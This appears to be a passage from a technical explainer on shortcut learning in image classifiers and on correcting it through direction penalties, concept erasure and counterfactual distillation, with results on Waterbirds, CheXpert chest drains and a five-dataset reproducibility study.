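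A corrected network can also be highly accurate while still relying on the shortcut. Suppose it computes the score 3b + s, where b is 1 for a waterbird and 0 for a landbird, and s is 1 for a water background and 0 for land. If it outputs "waterbird" for scores above 2, it classifies all four combinations correctly, although a water background still adds 1 to the score. But if a waterbird is half hidden and contributes 1.5 instead of 3, the network classifies it correctly on water and incorrectly on land. Researchers can detect this reliance by changing the background and measuring how the score changes, even when the network makes no errors.

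### Penalising sensitivity to a direction

Instead of removing a direction, researchers can train the network to ignore it. They add a penalty to the training objective:

total loss = task loss + λ × average of (∇s(z)·v)².

Here s(z) is the readout's score for z, ∇s(z) is its gradient, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a linear readout, the gradient is the weight vector w, so the penalty is zero exactly when w·v = 0.

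A model can therefore avoid the penalty while still encoding the cue. In the classifier with u1 and u2, switching the readout from u1 + u2 to u1 − u2 reduces the penalty to zero without changing the representation.

Right Reason ClArC, a 2024 successor to the projective version, uses a penalty of this kind. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* points out that this method can exempt classes for which the feature is legitimate, whereas a projection affects every class. However, Anders and colleagues warned that people can alter a model to produce arbitrary attribution maps without changing its predictions. Training against an explanation can therefore achieve a low penalty without correcting what the model uses.

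Fel and colleagues, at the AI company Goodfire, tested seven penalties. Gradient is the penalty described above. Gradient × Input multiplies the gradient along v by the representation's component along v. Shuffle replaces that component with another image's and penalises the change in score. They proved that, for a linear readout on a fixed representation, all seven lead to the same solutions, provided the readout can fit the labels equally well without v.

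The choice of direction mattered more. A probe finds the direction that best detects a cue, which may not be the direction in which the cue moves the representation. If the background s replaces the label in the earlier suppressor example, then x₁ = s + η and x₂ = η. The best detector is x₁ − x₂, but changing the background moves only x₁. Penalizing sensitivity along (1, −1) would not penalize the readout x₁ + x₂, which still responds to the background.

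Fel and colleagues therefore used the direction given by the difference between the average representations with and without the cue. In one comparison on Waterbirds with a fixed representation, this direction gave about 90% worst-group accuracy, compared with about 80% for a logistic probe's direction. A direction chosen only for how well it predicts the background gave 61% to 63%.

### Waterbirds without exceptions

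For their main experiment, Fel and colleagues used the training set in which all 2,066 birds match their backgrounds. They estimated the background direction from 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds, without bird-type labels. They then tested DINOv2 on 256 other birds, again on both backgrounds.

The first training regime froze DINOv2 and trained only the readout. All seven penalties brought worst-group accuracy above 95% with a linear readout and above 94% with a three-layer one. The second regime trained the whole network and applied the penalty to the final representation. Worst-group accuracy was 93% to 97.7%, compared with 51.6% for ordinary training. The third also trained the whole network but applied the penalty at block 9, an intermediate stage. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 85.9% for Gradient × Input to 93.8% for Shuffle.

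The three baselines (projection, LEACE and INLP) erase the background from the representation. LEACE equalises the average representations of the two backgrounds, and INLP repeatedly trains a probe and removes its direction. The baselines matched the penalties when DINOv2 was frozen but were less accurate at block 9.

Each test bird appeared on both backgrounds, so the gains are good evidence that the networks relied less on the background. The training labels alone could not have produced this result, because the background predicted them as well as the bird did. The extra information came from the 128 paired images, and few real datasets include such pairs.

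Some of the corrected networks still encoded the background. When all of the network's weights could change and the Gradient penalty acted on the final representation, the original background probe kept an AUROC near 1.0. So worst-group accuracy could improve while the network still encoded the cue.

### How a cue survives its removal

A network that is still training can start to encode the cue along a different direction, where the penalty no longer acts. This happened when Fel and colleagues kept the penalty fixed along the original direction, so they re-estimated the direction every 100 training steps in the main experiment. In a separate test, re-estimating it every 50 steps raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95%. When they re-estimated it only every 5,000 steps, the output's dependence on the background increased again between updates. Projection carries the same risk, so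 anyone who retrains a network after a projection should freeze the layers before it.

The Gradient × Input penalty often had a different effect. It is small if the readout ignores v, but also if the representation has no component along v. When the researchers applied the penalty to the final representation and kept updating its direction, land and water images of the same bird type merged. Even a new nonlinear probe could not tell them apart, which suggests that the network had stopped encoding the background.

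LEACE at block 9 only seemed to do the same. The original background probe fell to an AUROC of 0.44 and a new linear probe reached 0.59, both close to guessing. But a nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98, and linear probes could detect the background again within two layers. LEACE equalised the average representations for the two backgrounds but not their covariance, which describes how the entries of the representation vary together.

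A two-unit example shows how covariance can store a background. Let b now be 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and let s be 1 for water and −1 for land. Let p = b and q = b × s. As before, ReLU turns negative numbers into 0.

| Image | p | q | ReLU(p + q) + ReLU(−p − q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Landbird on water | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Waterbird on land | 1 | −1 | 0 |
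| Landbird on land | −1 | 1 | 0 |

If the four combinations are equally common, p and q each average zero on both backgrounds, and so does any weighted sum of them. But p and q always have the same sign on water and opposite signs on land. The last column shows that one ordinary layer can turn this pattern back into a number that a linear readout can use.

Fel and colleagues found a similar code in a simulation with a small network. They re-estimated and erased the cue's linear direction at regular intervals during training. When they did this at least every ten steps, a linear probe could barely detect the cue. But after a fresh erasure, the network's accuracy was still 80%, above the 65.2% that is the best possible without the cue, so the network was still using the cue in a form that the probe could not detect and the erasure did not remove.

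### Specifying what a readout should rely on

Fel and colleagues also used penalties that each applied only when a chosen sparse-autoencoder feature was active. For ImageNet pictures of English springer dogs, one rule was to rely on the tongue when visible and otherwise on the ears. They froze the DINOv3 network and trained only the readouts, then checked them by masking parts of the pictures.

For chain saws, one readout was trained to rely on the saw and another on the wood being cut. Masking the saw lowered the first readout's score by about 63%, and masking the wood lowered the second's by about 75%. Masking the other region lowered each readout's score little or not at all.

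The researchers also built in a shortcut on purpose. They trained one golf ball readout to rely on a watermark if there was one and otherwise on the ball. In pictures with a watermark, masking the watermark lowered this readout's score by about 33%, while masking the ball lowered it by about 6%. When they masked the watermark for a readout trained to rely on the ball, its score did not drop. The readouts for each class received identical representations, so a researcher could not have told from the representation alone which region the output relied on.

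### Chest drains and AI judges

Doctors commonly treat pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, with a chest drain, so a classifier can learn to detect the treatment instead of the disease. Fel and colleagues trained a linear readout on RAD-DINO, a frozen network for medical images, using 1,152 CheXpert chest X-rays, half with both pneumothorax and a drain and half with neither. The readout's worst-group accuracy was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% when it was trained on balanced groups.

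They then tried to find the shortcut without using drain labels to define it. They trained a sparse autoencoder on RAD-DINO's activations and kept the 120 features that best separated X-rays with and without pneumothorax. An AI agent based on the language model Claude Opus 5.5 examined the five X-rays that most activated each feature, with the active patches marked.

One agent was told about the drains and identified 24 features as tubes or drains. Another was told only to look for cues that were not evidence of pneumothorax, and it chose 38 features, including some for electrode leads, printed text and image borders. The researchers used each agent's features to sort X-rays by how strongly they showed the suspected cue, then calculated directions from the differences.

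When the direction was based on drain annotations, both penalties and erasure closed most of the gap to balanced training. When the agents' features were used, eight directions worked better than one, and some penalties matched or exceeded balanced training. The extra directions may have captured drains in different positions, or other cues that accompany pneumothorax. The improvement therefore supports the agents' choice of features but does not show that those features tracked only drains.

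The accuracy figures are also imprecise, because each test group contained only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Even the target of 56.0% is only slightly better than guessing. The procedure also used drain labels indirectly. The researchers used the agents' features to sort 600 X-rays they had already balanced by drain and disease, and they chose their settings by worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set. A hospital whose X-rays always showed drain and disease together could not reproduce either step.

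### Five correction methods with scarce data

The 2026 reproducibility study compared correction methods when very few training images break the correlation between the shortcut and the class. It included last-layer refitting, Sagawa and colleagues' Group DRO, projective ClArC (P-ClArC) and Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC). The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), edits each image until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the edit changed the image's true class. If it didn't, CFKD adds the edited image to the training set with its original label.

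The researchers applied these methods to ResNet-18 networks that they had trained from scratch on five datasets:

- Squares: the label is the brightness of a small square, and the cue is the brightness of the background.
- Smiling: the label is a smile, and the cue is how opaque a watermark is.
- Blond: the label is hair colour, and the cue is gender.
- Camelyon17: the label is cancer in a tissue image, and the cue is the hospital's colour cast.
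- Follicles: the label is the maturity of an ovarian follicle, and the cue is its size.

Every dataset except Follicles had a symmetric version, in which 98% of each class had its usual cue, and an asymmetric version, in which the cue was skewed in only one class. Each rare group had eight training images and two validation images. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent. The four methods that need group labels were given the true ones.

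| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 88.3 | 53.6 | 37.3 | 50.3 | 4.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 63.0 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 51.2 | 32.6 | 27.6 | 4.8 | 34.1 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 84.4 | 65.4 | 14.3 | 42.7 | 1.5 |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 38.8 | 39.4 | 35.8 |
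| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 55.8 | 43.0 | 41.8 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 | 45.9 | 68.7 | 62.6 | 53.9 | 23.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 36.2 | 54.9 | 65.3 | 75.6 | 60.5 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 70.8 |

CFKD ranked first most often, with the highest average accuracy across groups in six of the nine cases and the highest worst-group accuracy in four. RR-ClArC came second overall.

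However, the comparison favoured CFKD. Its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which stood in for a human expert and supplied information that the other methods lacked. Sidney Bender, one of the study's two authors, also helped develop CFKD. Refitting was at a disadvantage outside Follicles because it had only 32 images, all from the original training set. The networks had already learned to classify most of these correctly, so there was little error left to correct. Kirichenko and colleagues had recommended held-out images instead.

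Correction based on explanations failed most clearly on the asymmetric version of Camelyon17. Average accuracy across groups was 75.4% both before correction and after CFKD, and 75.1% after RR-ClArC. P-ClArC raised it to 81.5% and refitting raised it to 81.8%. CFKD's edited images looked plausible, and the researchers could not find out why it had failed.

Group labels are rarely available, so the researchers repeated the comparison with labels from spectral relevance analysis. The analysis produced usable labels in only five of the nine cases, usually after the researchers had marked the clusters by hand. In the symmetric Smiling data, only 20% of the images it placed in one rare group belonged there. On Follicles, RR-ClArC raised average accuracy across groups from 72.5% to 79.8% with the true labels, but reduced it to 68.8% with labels from the analysis.

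A correction can fail even if the diagnosis was right. The researchers may have applied it at the wrong layer. On Squares, P-ClArC worked best directly after the first convolutional layer. On the asymmetric Blond data it worked best at layer 6, but layer 1 scored best on the validation images. The researchers may also have discarded a good correction. On the symmetric Smiling data, one RR-ClArC network trained with the inaccurate labels did about as well on the test images as the best one trained with true labels. The researchers did not select it because another network scored higher on the mislabelled validation set.
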